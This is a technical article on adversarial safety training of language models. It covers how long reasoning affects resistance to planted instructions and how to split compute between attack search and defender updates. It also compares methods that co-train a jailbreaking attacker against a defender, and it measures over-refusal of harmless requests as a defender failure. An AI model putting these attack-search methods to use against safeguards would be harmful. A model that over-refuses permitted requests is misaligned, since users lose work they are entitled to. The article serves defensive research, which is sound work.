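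The result reverses if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained the planted instruction, the secret or unsafe material. By that measure, the share of planted instructions that one 14-billion-parameter model resisted fell from about 90% to less than 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This is serious when the reasoning reveals a secret. It matters less when a model only mentions a planted instruction and then ignores it, although a model that calls tools while reasoning could act on the instruction before it gives its final answer.

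Reasoning also seems to work better in models that have already had adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues compared three related image-and-text models under an attack that altered the image, and gave each model a written instruction to resist the attack. They then spent more compute simply by repeating that instruction. The table shows the average number of attack steps needed to succeed:

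| Adversarial training | No instruction | Instruction five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

With a weaker attack, the lightly trained model also benefited more clearly. In a larger reasoning model, McDonald and colleagues likewise found that thousands of tokens of reasoning brought significant gains only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Their explanation is that a model can follow a safety instruction only if it can still make sense of the altered input. In these experiments, compute used for answering increased the value of compute used for training but could not replace it.

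A laboratory uses compute for adversarial training once, but for extra reasoning every time the model answers. At $2N$ operations per token, an extra 1,000 tokens on each of a billion answers takes $2 \times 10^{12}N$ operations, slightly more than the $1.8 \times 10^{12}N$ used to pretrain a Pythia model. On Canale's fitted curve for spam, adversarial training needed at most 0.3% of pretraining compute, which would be enough for the same extra reasoning on only 2.7 million answers. The laboratory can reduce the compute used for reasoning by reserving long reasoning for high-stakes requests, but it then needs a method of identifying them that attackers can't easily fool.

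## Calculating the split within one training run

Once a laboratory knows roughly what compute achieves on each side, it can calculate what share of compute to use for search. No published study seems to have fitted a formula for this choice in adversarial training, so the two rules below are new models, and the numbers in their examples are invented. The exponent rule is for runs in which extra search can partly make up for fewer updates, and vice versa. The cost rule is for runs in which every update uses up a fixed number of newly found failures.

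### The closest published results

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a law for image classifiers that predicts the loss under attack from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The law shows how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data, but not between search and updates, because every run used ten attack steps per image. With those steps, a training iteration took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, so search always used close to 8/9 of the compute.

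Work on reinforcement learning comes closer to the question. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained programs on simulated control tasks and divided one budget between collecting experience and learning from it. The best number of updates per unit of experience followed a power law in the total budget, and a curve fitted to small budgets predicted the best ratio at larger ones. Collecting experience resembles searching for failures, except that a defender gets harder to attack as it improves, while a simulated robot doesn't get harder to learn from as the program improves.

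The nearest evidence for language models comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its method, PATCHER, protects open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain on harmful examples. PATCHER simulates such an attack for 300 steps and records how far the weights moved. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to behave safely even with that shift in its weights. Each defence step computes two losses and each attack step computes one, so the attack uses about 13% of the compute, assuming examples of equal length. That share would rise to about 23% with a fresh attack every 500 defence steps, or about 43% with one every 200.

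| Approximate search share | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 18.2% | 18.1% |
| 23% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| 43% | 8.8% | 13.9% |

AdvBench and BeaverTails are sets of harmful requests. Raising the simulated attack's share of compute from 13% to 23% helped on both, but raising it again to 43% helped on only one. Cutting the attack to 50 steps, or about 2% of compute, gave poor protection, and extending it beyond 300 steps added little. The runs may have differed in total compute, so they can't show which share is best, but they suggest that attack search has diminishing returns.

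### The exponent rule

Let $S$ be search compute, $U$ update compute and $C$ the total. Let $R$ be the defender's robustness, measured for example as the compute an outside attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Suppose that

$$R = k\,S^{\alpha}U^{\beta}, \qquad S + U = C.$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the returns exponents of search and updates. If $x$ is the search share, then $S = xC$ and $U = (1-x)C$, so

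$$R = k\,C^{\alpha+\beta}\,x^{\alpha}(1-x)^{\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives $\alpha/x = \beta/(1-x)$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best search share is 75%. The table shows how much worse other shares would be. The last column gives the extra total compute needed to restore robustness to its best level without changing the share.

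| Search share | Robustness lost | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 73% |
| 50% | 10% | 14% |
| 65% | 2% | 2% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 3% | 3% |
| 95% | 16% | 25% |
| 99% | 38% | 82% |

A laboratory that gets within ten percentage points of the best share loses very little. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similarly flat optimum for model size, where a model half the ideal size needed only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. Mistakes matter more near the ends of the range. A laboratory that spends 95% of its compute on search, 20 points too much, has only a fifth of the update compute it should have.

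The exponents also determine how much extra compute on one side makes up for a cut on the other. In this example, a laboratory that halved its update compute could keep the same robustness with 26% more search. If it halved its search compute instead, it would need eight times as many updates.

If the share stays fixed, robustness grows as $C^{\alpha+\beta}$, so the offense-defense slope is the sum of the two exponents, which is 0.8 here. Every slope that Howe and colleagues measured was below 1, so a laboratory whose fitted exponents add up to much more than 1 should check its measurements.

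The rule doesn't depend on how much compute each attack takes. If better software cut that amount to a tenth, $k$ would rise and the defender would end up more robust, but the best share would still be 75%. The laboratory would run ten times as many attacks instead of moving compute to updates. This only makes sense if the extra attacks are still useful, which is one reason to check the form of the curve as well as its exponents.

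Under the formula, updates can also replace search without limit, which is unlikely to be true. Rybkin and colleagues found that more updates on each piece of experience reduced the amount of experience needed, but never below a minimum. A defender probably also needs a minimum variety of failures, however long it trains on them.

### When the best share depends on the budget

Another plausible formula has the same shape as the law for image classifiers:

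$$L = \frac{A}{S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{U^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here too little search and too few updates each add their own loss. The best split is the one at which a little more compute would reduce both losses equally fast:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{S^{\alpha+1}} = \frac{\beta B}{U^{\beta+1}}.$$

With the same exponents as before and $A = B = 1$, the best search share is 73% for a budget of 1 unit, 42% for 100 units and 17% for 10,000 units. The loss from too little search shrinks quickly as the budget grows, so most of the remaining loss comes from too few updates. The exponent rule gives 75% at every budget.

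A laboratory can't tell these two formulas apart with a pilot at a single budget, so it needs to rerun at least some of the shares with several times the compute and see whether the best share changes.

### The cost rule

Sometimes more of one side can't replace the other at all. If the defender has already learned everything it can from the failures in hand, more updates achieve nothing, and new failures achieve nothing until the defender trains on them. Suppose each attempt costs $c_s$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and training on one failure costs $c_u$. Finding a failure takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so

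$$\text{search share} = \frac{c_s/p}{c_s/p + c_u}.$$

The update cost $c_u$ should include every pass over the failure and the harmless examples that go with it. With $c_s = 1$ and $c_u = 10$, the results are:

| Attack success rate | Cost of finding one failure | Search share | Failures handled with 12,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 17% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 600 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91% | 109 |
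| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99% | 12 |

The search share should therefore grow as the defender improves. Howe and colleagues strengthened their attack during training, but they followed a fixed schedule instead of adjusting the share to the success rate.

A wrong share does more harm under this rule than under the exponent rule. When the best share is 50%, a laboratory that uses 25% finds half as many failures as it could have handled at the best share. At 75%, it finds more than enough failures but can train on only half as many as at the best share. If the laboratory sets the share at 17% early on and never changes it, then once the success rate has fallen to 0.01, it will handle 82% fewer failures than it could at the best share.

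The rule also helps explain why adversarial training spread more slowly in language than in image classification. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out that an attack on an image classifier can succeed after one gradient evaluation, whereas the text attacks of the time needed thousands. If an update takes about as much compute as one evaluation, the attacker's share is 50% for images and at least 99.9% for text.

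### Which failures to count

To use the cost rule, the laboratory has to decide how strong each attempt should be. When attacks rarely work, the success rate grows as the compute per attempt raised to the power $a$, the attacker's exponent. The average compute needed to find a failure therefore grows as the compute per attempt raised to the power $1-a$. If $a$ is 0.5, an attempt with four times the compute is twice as likely to succeed, so each failure takes twice as much compute to find. Whenever $a$ is below 1, many weak attempts seem to find more failures than a few strong ones using the same total compute.

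However, failures that take little compute to find may not teach the defender much about stronger attacks. Canale also looked at Pythia models trained against RandomToken, the attack that tries random strings. None of them, at any size or stage of training, got GCG's success rate down to the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. A laboratory should compare the compute per failure only among attacks whose failures help the defender resist the attackers it expects.

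Some apparent failures aren't genuine. Bartoldson and colleagues had people look at the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best classifier, and judged 727 (28%) invalid because the image had become ambiguous or now seemed to show something else. If the same share of a language model's apparent failures were mistaken and the laboratory discarded them before training, finding each genuine failure would take 38% more compute. At a success rate of 0.1, the search share in the example would rise from 50% to 58%.

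Beyond some point, searching harder is also no longer the best use of compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied a similar choice in about 120,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem several times before each update, so a fixed compute budget can go to more attempts per problem or to more updates. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easier problems, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when the researchers tried up to 2,048. On the harder ones, the best number levelled off sooner because additional attempts went mostly to problems that the model almost never solved and so couldn't learn from.

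*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) makes a stronger case for fewer attempts. Training with 5 attempts per problem reached about the same final performance as training with 64, using a fraction of the compute. The advantage of 5 was especially clear on one measure of hard-problem performance. Cheng and colleagues also found small numbers of attempts best at low budgets, but in their experiments, training with few attempts eventually stopped improving performance, while training with more continued to improve it. Neither result translates directly into a search share. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, count only the attempts, not the compute for updates.

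A safety team can't simply skip the hardest cases, because an outside attacker might find them, but it can use the attacker's budget to decide when to stop searching. If outside attackers would spend at most \$12,500 and the next failure would cost the laboratory \$50,000 to find, an attacker who searches no more efficiently would probably not find it either. The laboratory should set the limit lower if it expects many attackers, since one of them may get lucky and share the result.

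### Repairs one at a time

The cost rule treats $p$ as given, but $p$ falls as the laboratory repairs failures. Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorems describe how this happens. Their basic bound is that $\log(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ rounds are enough to repair all $N$ attacks with probability at least $1-\delta$. An unresolved attack turns up in each round with probability at least $\epsilon$, so it survives $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^t \le e^{-\epsilon t}$. The chance that any of the $N$ attacks survives is therefore at most $N e^{-\epsilon t}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound.

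The number of attacks matters much less than the chance of discovery. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a thousand attacks require 991 rounds and a million require 1,682. But $\epsilon$ is often smaller when there are more attacks. If each round draws one of the $N$ attacks at random, then $\epsilon = 1/N$, and the bound for a thousand attacks is about 9,900 rounds.

For random draws, Majumdar and Chavan also calculate the average. When $j$ attacks are still unresolved, a draw finds one of them with probability $j/N$, so the next success takes $N/j$ rounds on average. Adding up these waits from $j = N$ down to 1 gives

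$$N\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N\right) = N H_N,$$

where $H_N$ is shorthand for the sum in brackets. For a thousand attacks this comes to about 7,485 rounds. If each draw costs 1 unit and each repair 10, as in the cost rule's example, the run divides as follows:

| Stage | Search | Repairs | Search share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 attacks | 693 | 5,000 | 12% |
| Next 490 | 3,864 | 4,900 | 44% |
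| Last 10 | 2,929 | 100 | 97% |

The last ten attacks take 17% of the total compute. A laboratory willing to leave those ten (1% of the attacks) unrepaired could save that 17%, provided they aren't the ones outside attackers are most likely to try.

### Repairs that generalise

When one repair covers a whole family of related attacks, the same sum runs over the $m$ families instead, and the average is $mH_m$ rounds, or about 29 for ten equal families. Repairing the thousand attacks one at a time takes 17,485 units in total, compared with 129 units by family if a broad repair takes no more compute than a narrow one.

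A broad repair will probably take more training, but it can be worthwhile even if it takes far more. In this example, the laboratory would break even if repairing a family took about 175 times as much compute as repairing a single attack. At 100 times as much, the total would be 10,029 units, of which search would make up only 0.3%. When repairs generalise, the laboratory may therefore do better to train longer on the failures it already has than to follow the advice to increase the search share over time.

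Families differ in how easy they are to find. If a member of family $i$ turns up with probability at least $\eta_i$ per round, Majumdar and Chavan show that the average number of rounds is at most the sum of $1/\eta_i$ over all families. Nine families with a 10% chance each contribute 90 rounds to this bound, and one family with a 0.1% chance contributes 1,000. Extra search compute helps most when it makes the rarest family easier to find, even if the overall success rate hardly changes.

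Using several kinds of attack can help with this. Suppose one method finds family A 10% of the time and family B 0.1% of the time, and another method does the reverse. If a laboratory uses only one method, the 0.1% family determines the bound $\log(N/\delta)/\epsilon$. If it picks a method at random in each round, it has about a 5% chance of finding each family, which cuts the bound by a factor of about 50. This doesn't increase search compute if both methods use the same amount.

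### Testing the assumptions

These results assume that repairs always work. Majumdar and Chavan relax this assumption by letting a repair clear a family with probability $r$ once the laboratory has found one of its members. The chance of both finding and clearing the family is then $\eta r$, which replaces $\eta$ in the bound. If half of all repairs fail, the bound doubles, as long as the failed repairs do no harm. The probability $r$ has to refer to the failures that the search finds, which may be harder to repair than typical ones.

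This version of the theorem also supports using the exponent rule. If $\eta$ grows as search compute per round to the power $\alpha$, and $r$ as update compute per round to the power $\beta$, then the number of rounds is smallest when search gets $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of each round's compute. This reasoning no longer holds when $r$ is close to 1, because further updates can't make a repair much more certain. Any extra compute should then go to search.

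To check a repair, the laboratory has to try the attack again, and one retry isn't enough if the model's answers vary. If the attack still works 1% of the time, the laboratory needs 299 independent retries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If it works 10% of the time, 29 are enough. Trying close variants of the attack shows whether the repair covers the whole family or only part of it. In the work of Howe and colleagues, for example, training protected models against attack text at the end of a prompt but not at the start.

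The theorems also assume that later training doesn't undo earlier repairs. Suppose that each repaired attack has a probability $q$ of coming back in any round, while each unresolved attack has a probability $\epsilon$ of being found and repaired. In the long run, the unresolved fraction settles at

$$\frac{q}{q+\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $q = 0.1\%$, about 9% of attacks are open at any time, however long training continues. Doubling $\epsilon$ through more search would lower this to 4.8%. Halving $q$ through more training on old failures would have the same effect and might well take less compute.

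Models can forget how to handle older and easier cases when training concentrates on the latest and hardest ones. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained only on hard problems became much worse at easy ones. Mixing in easy problems mostly prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones. Howe and colleagues kept old attacks in their training pool and drew up to 800 of each round's 1,000 examples from it, favouring recent attacks and those that still caused a high loss. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing set of known attacks and harmless requests, and testing every new version of the defence against all of them.

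Finally, every attack must remain discoverable, so the chance of discovery may fall over time, but not too fast. Suppose the laboratory has a $1/t$ chance of finding an attack in round $t$, starting with the second round. The attack remains undiscovered at the end of round $n$ with probability $1/n$, so the laboratory is certain to find it eventually. If the chance is $1/t^2$ instead, there is a 50% chance that the laboratory never finds the attack. As the defender improves, a laboratory may have to increase its search compute to keep the chance of discovery from falling too quickly.

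For some failures that chance is zero from the start, as it was for Canale's backdoor when safety training never included the trigger. Neither rule applies to a failure that the internal attacker can't find.

### A small pilot

A laboratory can estimate the exponents with a few small runs before committing to a large one. It should use the same total compute in each run, vary only the search share, and measure robustness with attacks that none of the runs trained on. With invented results, the pilot might look like this:

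| Search share | Robustness (best = 100) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 64 |
| 50% | 90 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 95% | 84 |

The exponents come from fitting

$$\log R = \log k + \alpha\log S + \beta\log U.$$

From the first run to the third, search compute triples and update compute falls to a third, so robustness changes by a factor of $3^{\alpha-\beta}$. The measured factor is about 1.55, so $\alpha - \beta$ is about 0.4. Either of the other runs then gives a $\beta$ of about 0.2, so $\alpha$ is about 0.6 and the best share for search is about 75%.

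The reliability of this answer depends on which shares the pilot tests. If the laboratory relied on the 50% run to find $\beta$, a 5% error in that measurement could put the best share anywhere from 68% to 95%. The same error in the 95% run would leave it between 73% and 77%. A pilot should therefore include at least one run with a lopsided split, although the power law may not hold at extreme shares. If the range stays wide, a share in the middle is fairly safe. For example, a laboratory that could narrow the best share only to between 68% and 95% might choose 80% and lose at most about 5% of robustness.

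Each share needs several runs with different random seeds, because single runs are unreliable. When Canale analysed two seeds separately, the estimated exponents were 0.65 and 0.55, but neither was precise enough to support a conclusion. Each share also needs its own settings, because otherwise it could look bad only because its learning rate was wrong. Rybkin and colleagues had to change the learning rate and batch size along with the ratio of updates to data, and Cheng and colleagues got the best results when the learning rate grew as the square root of the batch size.

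The laboratory can get results for several budgets from the same runs by testing checkpoints during training. Cheng and colleagues plotted performance against compute for each setting and noted which curve was highest at each budget. This works for the search share too, if the attack doesn't follow a schedule that depends on the length of the run.

Extrapolating from the pilot to the full run is the least certain step. Rybkin and colleagues could extend a power law to larger budgets, but Cheng and colleagues needed a curve that flattened out, and a straight line through their early points would have put the number of attempts far too high. A laboratory can test its extrapolation by leaving out the largest pilot run and predicting its result from the others. Canale did this with the largest Pythia model, and the prediction held, though with a wide margin of error.

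Extrapolating from small models can also systematically underestimate the compute that large ones need. Canale proves that when the total compute for safety training is a sum of several power laws, the exponent measured on small models is too low for large ones. Suppose that correcting one kind of failure takes $10N^{0.3}$ units of compute and another takes $N^{0.9}$, where $N$ is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The overall exponent is about 0.35 at $N = 1$ and 0.82 at $N = 1{,}000$. Extrapolating from $N = 1$ would predict less than a quarter of the compute needed at $N = 1{,}000$. If only the update side is underestimated in this way, a laboratory that relies on the pilot will give too little compute to updates in the full run.

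During the full run, the laboratory can keep recalculating the cost rule from its logs, which record how much compute it uses to find and to train on each failure. It shouldn't change the split every time the estimates move, because they are noisy when successes are rare. Five successes in 500 attempts suggest a success rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.4% to 2.3%. With the compute figures from the earlier example, the best search share would then be between 81% and 96%. Ten times as many attempts at the same success rate would narrow that range to between 88% and 93%.

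## Scheduling updates when both models learn

The search share sets how much compute each side gets over a whole run, but not when. A lab that gives half its compute to a trained attacker could finish training the attacker before starting on the defender, or alternate between the two after every step. The order matters in co-training, where each model trains against the other's current version, because a model learns little from an opponent that is too weak or too strong.

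Four methods schedule these updates differently, and all four train defenders from Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows their results on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised with tricks collected from real users. Some of the requests are harmful, and others only look harmful.

| Method | Weights | Attacker's preparation | Schedule | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
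| Self-RedTeam (2025) | Shared | None | Both roles in every step | 86% → 49% | 99% → 98% |
| AdvGame (December 2025) | Separate | None | Both models in every step | 70% → 9% | 100% → 94% |
| MAGIC (February 2026) | Separate | Fine-tuning on example attacks | Turns of 15 steps, defender first | 70% → 20% | 99% → 97% |
| AdvGRPO (June 2026) | Separate | 200 steps of reinforcement learning | Turns of 10 steps | 86% → 32% | 99% → 96% |

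The table can't be used to rank the methods because the papers' tests clearly differed. Even the original model's attack success rate is 70% in two of the papers and 86% in the other two.

### One set of weights or two

In Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. At each step, a judge scores the exchanges, and a single update trains the model on a mixture of attacks and answers. The method rescales the rewards for each role separately before mixing them, which Liu and colleagues found critical for learning from two opposite goals. There is no update ratio to choose, so the balance between the roles depends on how many samples of each kind go into the batch.

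Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory, but Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that the two roles' goals pull the weights in conflicting directions. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduces AdvGame, also argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender.

The fairest available test of separate weights is a version of AdvGame that uses scores from a judge, much as Self-RedTeam does. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22%, compared with 41% for Self-RedTeam under the same evaluation. The rates were closer on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, here combined with ready-made attacks: 15% for AdvGame and 17% for Self-RedTeam. This version also changed the attacker's goal, so separate weights may not account for all of the improvement.

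### Updating two models in the same step

AdvGame trains its attacker and defender by preference optimisation, which requires only judging which of two texts is better. For each starting request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the defender learns to prefer it. The judge then compares the two winning answers to decide which prompt was the stronger attack, and the attacker learns to prefer that prompt. Both models update before the next batch.

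AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If the attacker's goal were simply the reverse of the defender's, it could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal.

Training ran for up to 48 hours or 1,000 steps on 16 H200 chips, half of them generating text and half updating the models. Removing one component at a time gave these attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B (DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts that people shared online):

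| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to break the defender | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest models generate the text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Averaging the models had a much larger effect. AdvGame normally generates its training text with running averages of the two models, which change more smoothly than the latest versions. Without this averaging (last row), most of the improvement on WildJailbreak disappeared.

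The averaging does not help every learning algorithm. In the score-based version of AdvGame, it raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22% to 56%. A laboratory should settle details like this before tuning the compute split between attacker and defender, because a poor choice could easily hide the effect of the split.

### Preparing the attacker

Safety-trained models make poor attackers because they often refuse to write attacks. AdvGame avoided this for Llama 3.1 8B by starting the attacker from a version of the model with refusals removed. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models with their safety training removed and found that most were still weak attackers without further training.

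MAGIC prepares its attacker with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The harmful examples came from 440 requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added reasoning to explain each rewrite. Another 20,000 examples turned harmless requests into suspicious-looking ones. The attacker and defender then took turns training for 15 steps each, with one attacker update for each defender update. Wen and colleagues planned 300 steps but stopped at 200.

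Their ablations on Qwen2.5 7B are a warning against judging a defender by attack success alone:

| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| Attacker prepared, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker not prepared | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
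| No attacker at all | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |

Every simpler version resisted attacks better than the full method, but also refused more of the disguised harmless requests. The version without an attacker refused half of them. Training against a prepared attacker that kept learning seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, prepares the attacker with reinforcement learning instead. The attacker first trains for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. The attacker and defender then train for up to 500 steps, alternating every 10. When both models started untrained, the defender soon dominated and had little left to learn from the attacker, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

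The ablations ran each version with three random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates and their standard deviations:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| No attacker pre-training | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Turns of 1 step instead of 10 | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

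All the averages favour pre-training, but three seeds are too few to be sure how much it helps. The ten-point gain on WildJailbreak is only about one standard error. Some runs without pre-training did much worse than others on that benchmark, which is the clearest sign there that pre-training helps.

The comparison also probably favours pre-training unfairly. Each version had a budget of 300 joint steps, which appears to exclude the 200 steps of preparation. If so, the full method used 500 steps, and some of its advantage may come from the extra compute.

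### How long each turn should last

In principle, turns can be too long or too short. During a long turn, the attacker may learn tricks that work only on one frozen version of the defender. During a very short one, neither side has time to learn much before its opponent changes.

In the AdvGRPO ablation, which tested this directly, turn length made little clear difference. Switching after every step raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak by about one percentage point, far less than the variation between seeds. The gap on DAN was five points, still within the noise. A lab with a limited budget for pilots would probably learn more by testing the attacker's preparation than by comparing turns of 10 and 15 steps.

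Turn length is also different from the update ratio. If the attacker and defender take equally long turns, they get equal numbers of updates, whether each turn lasts 1, 10 or 15 steps. To change the ratio, the laboratory would have to give one side longer turns, for example 20 attacker steps followed by 10 defender steps.

### Equal updates, unequal compute

MAGIC's one-to-one ratio doesn't divide its compute equally. In a defender step, the attacker writes one attack for each starting request and the defender writes four answers to it. In an attacker step, the attacker writes four attacks and the defender answers each once. Suppose, as in the earlier cost estimates, that the attacker, defender and judge each have $N$ parameters and every text is $D$ tokens long. The cost per starting request is then:

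| Operation | Attacker step | Defender step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | $8ND$ | $2ND$ |
| Writing answers | $8ND$ | $8ND$ |
| Judging | $8ND$ | $8ND$ |
| Updating weights | $24ND$ | $24ND$ |
| Total | $48ND$ | $42ND$ |

Attacker steps take 53% of the compute here, which is close to even. But MAGIC's attacker writes out its reasoning before each attack, while its defender answers directly. If this made the attacker's texts three times as long, an attacker step would use $112ND$ of compute and a defender step $46ND$, so attacker steps would take 71% of the total. To split compute equally, the laboratory would need about 2.4 defender steps for each attacker step. If the texts were equally long but the attacker were twice the defender's size, attacker steps would take 65%.

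AdvGame can instead use more compute on the defender than on the attacker, even though both models update once per batch. Each starting request produces two attacks and up to four answers, so the defender trains on up to twice as many texts. If the models are the same size and the texts the same length, the defender's update takes up to twice as much compute.

Preparatory training increases the attacker's share further. If AdvGRPO's 500 joint steps are split equally, the attacker gets 250 of them plus its earlier 200, or 64% of all training steps. These figures only approximate the search share, which also depends on whether the compute for the defender's answers is counted as the attacker's or the defender's, but they show that a nominal one-to-one ratio can be far from an even split.

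Chip hours can also make an unequal split of computation look equal. MAGIC assigns four GPUs to the attacker and four to the defender. If both sets stay reserved for the whole run, the two sides use equal chip hours, no matter how few operations one of them performs.

### What image generators can teach

Unequal update rates have a precedent in generative adversarial networks (GANs), to which Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their set-up. A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, allowed for several discriminator updates per generator update, but used one in their experiments because it took the least compute.

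"Generative Adversarial Nets" describes a problem much like the one in AdvGRPO. Early in training, the discriminator could reject the generator's crude images with near certainty, which left the generator with almost no gradient to learn from. The paper addresses this by changing the generator's loss.

A 2017 variant, the Wasserstein GAN, updates the generator's opponent (called the critic) five times for each generator update. This is possible because the Wasserstein loss gives the generator a useful gradient even when the critic is very well trained. Other researchers kept the number of updates equal and gave the two networks different learning rates.

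The best ratio therefore depends on what the losing side can learn from a loss. In AdvGRPO and MAGIC, giving extra updates to the side that is already winning would produce more groups of attempts with identical rewards, from which a model learns nothing. A judge that gives partial credit, as AdvGRPO's does, makes such groups less common, because two failed attacks can still earn different scores.

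It is harder to say which side should get the extra updates. GAN developers want the generator and use the critic to train it. A laboratory likewise uses its internal attacker to train the defender, so by analogy the attacker should get more updates. The min-max objective of adversarial training also supports this choice, since it assumes that the attacker has found the worst input before the defender changes. But Wen and colleagues reverse this order. Their attacker is optimized against a defender that already gives the best possible answer to every prompt. That setup would call for more defender updates, but they give both models the same number.

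### Learning rates and the attacker's size

A higher learning rate makes each update change the weights more without using more compute, so a laboratory can speed up one side without changing the search share. MAGIC and AdvGRPO both use the same learning rate for both models during joint training, but AdvGRPO penalises the attacker twice as heavily as the defender for drifting from its starting point.

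If researchers double the attacker's updates and the defender improves, the attacker may simply have been learning too slowly before. A higher learning rate might have achieved the same result without the extra updates, so an experiment that compares update ratios needs to tune the learning rate separately for each one.

A larger attacker, by contrast, does cost more. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes:

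| Test | 7-billion attacker | 14-billion attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, but that defender refused more harmless requests. These results come from single runs. The larger attacker took about twice as much compute per token, and the laboratory could have used the extra compute to train the smaller one for longer. The results suggest that a more capable attacker helps, but they don't show that it is the best use of the compute.

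### The mix of harmful and harmless requests

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but they differ in which ones the attacker rewrites. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In MAGIC, it rewrites all of them. In AdvGRPO, it rewrites only harmful requests, and the harmless ones go to the defender unchanged.

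Leaving harmless requests unchanged saves search compute, but gives the defender less practice with harmless requests that look like attacks. In the MAGIC ablation without an attacker, the defender answered nearly all plain harmless requests but only half of the disguised ones, a problem that testing only plain requests would have missed.

How well the attacker rewrites prompts also matters. After AdvGame training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99%, while Qwen2.5 7B still answered 94%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* attributes the drop to the Llama attacker, which covered a narrower range of prompts and probably produced too few convincing harmless ones. Self-RedTeam showed a similar gap between the two models. Over-refusal may therefore be a reason to improve the attacker, even when the defender already resists most harmful requests.

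### Comparison with fixed attacks

Three of the four methods come with a comparison between co-training and training the defender alone, against either a fixed set of attacks or an attacker that no longer learns to break it. The attack success rates below are again for WildJailbreak:

| Method and defender | Fixed | Co-trained | Was compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | 51.4% | 27.2% | No: co-training took 44–48% longer where timed |
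| The same, with ordinary training added | 50.5% | 37.2% | Roughly, on one smaller model |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | 16.6% | 8.5% | Not shown: same limit on hours and steps |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | 19.8% | Not shown |

The first comparison has the largest gain, but the co-trained model had more compute, so the gain can't be credited to the split. It might have come from more training samples, fresher attacks or both.

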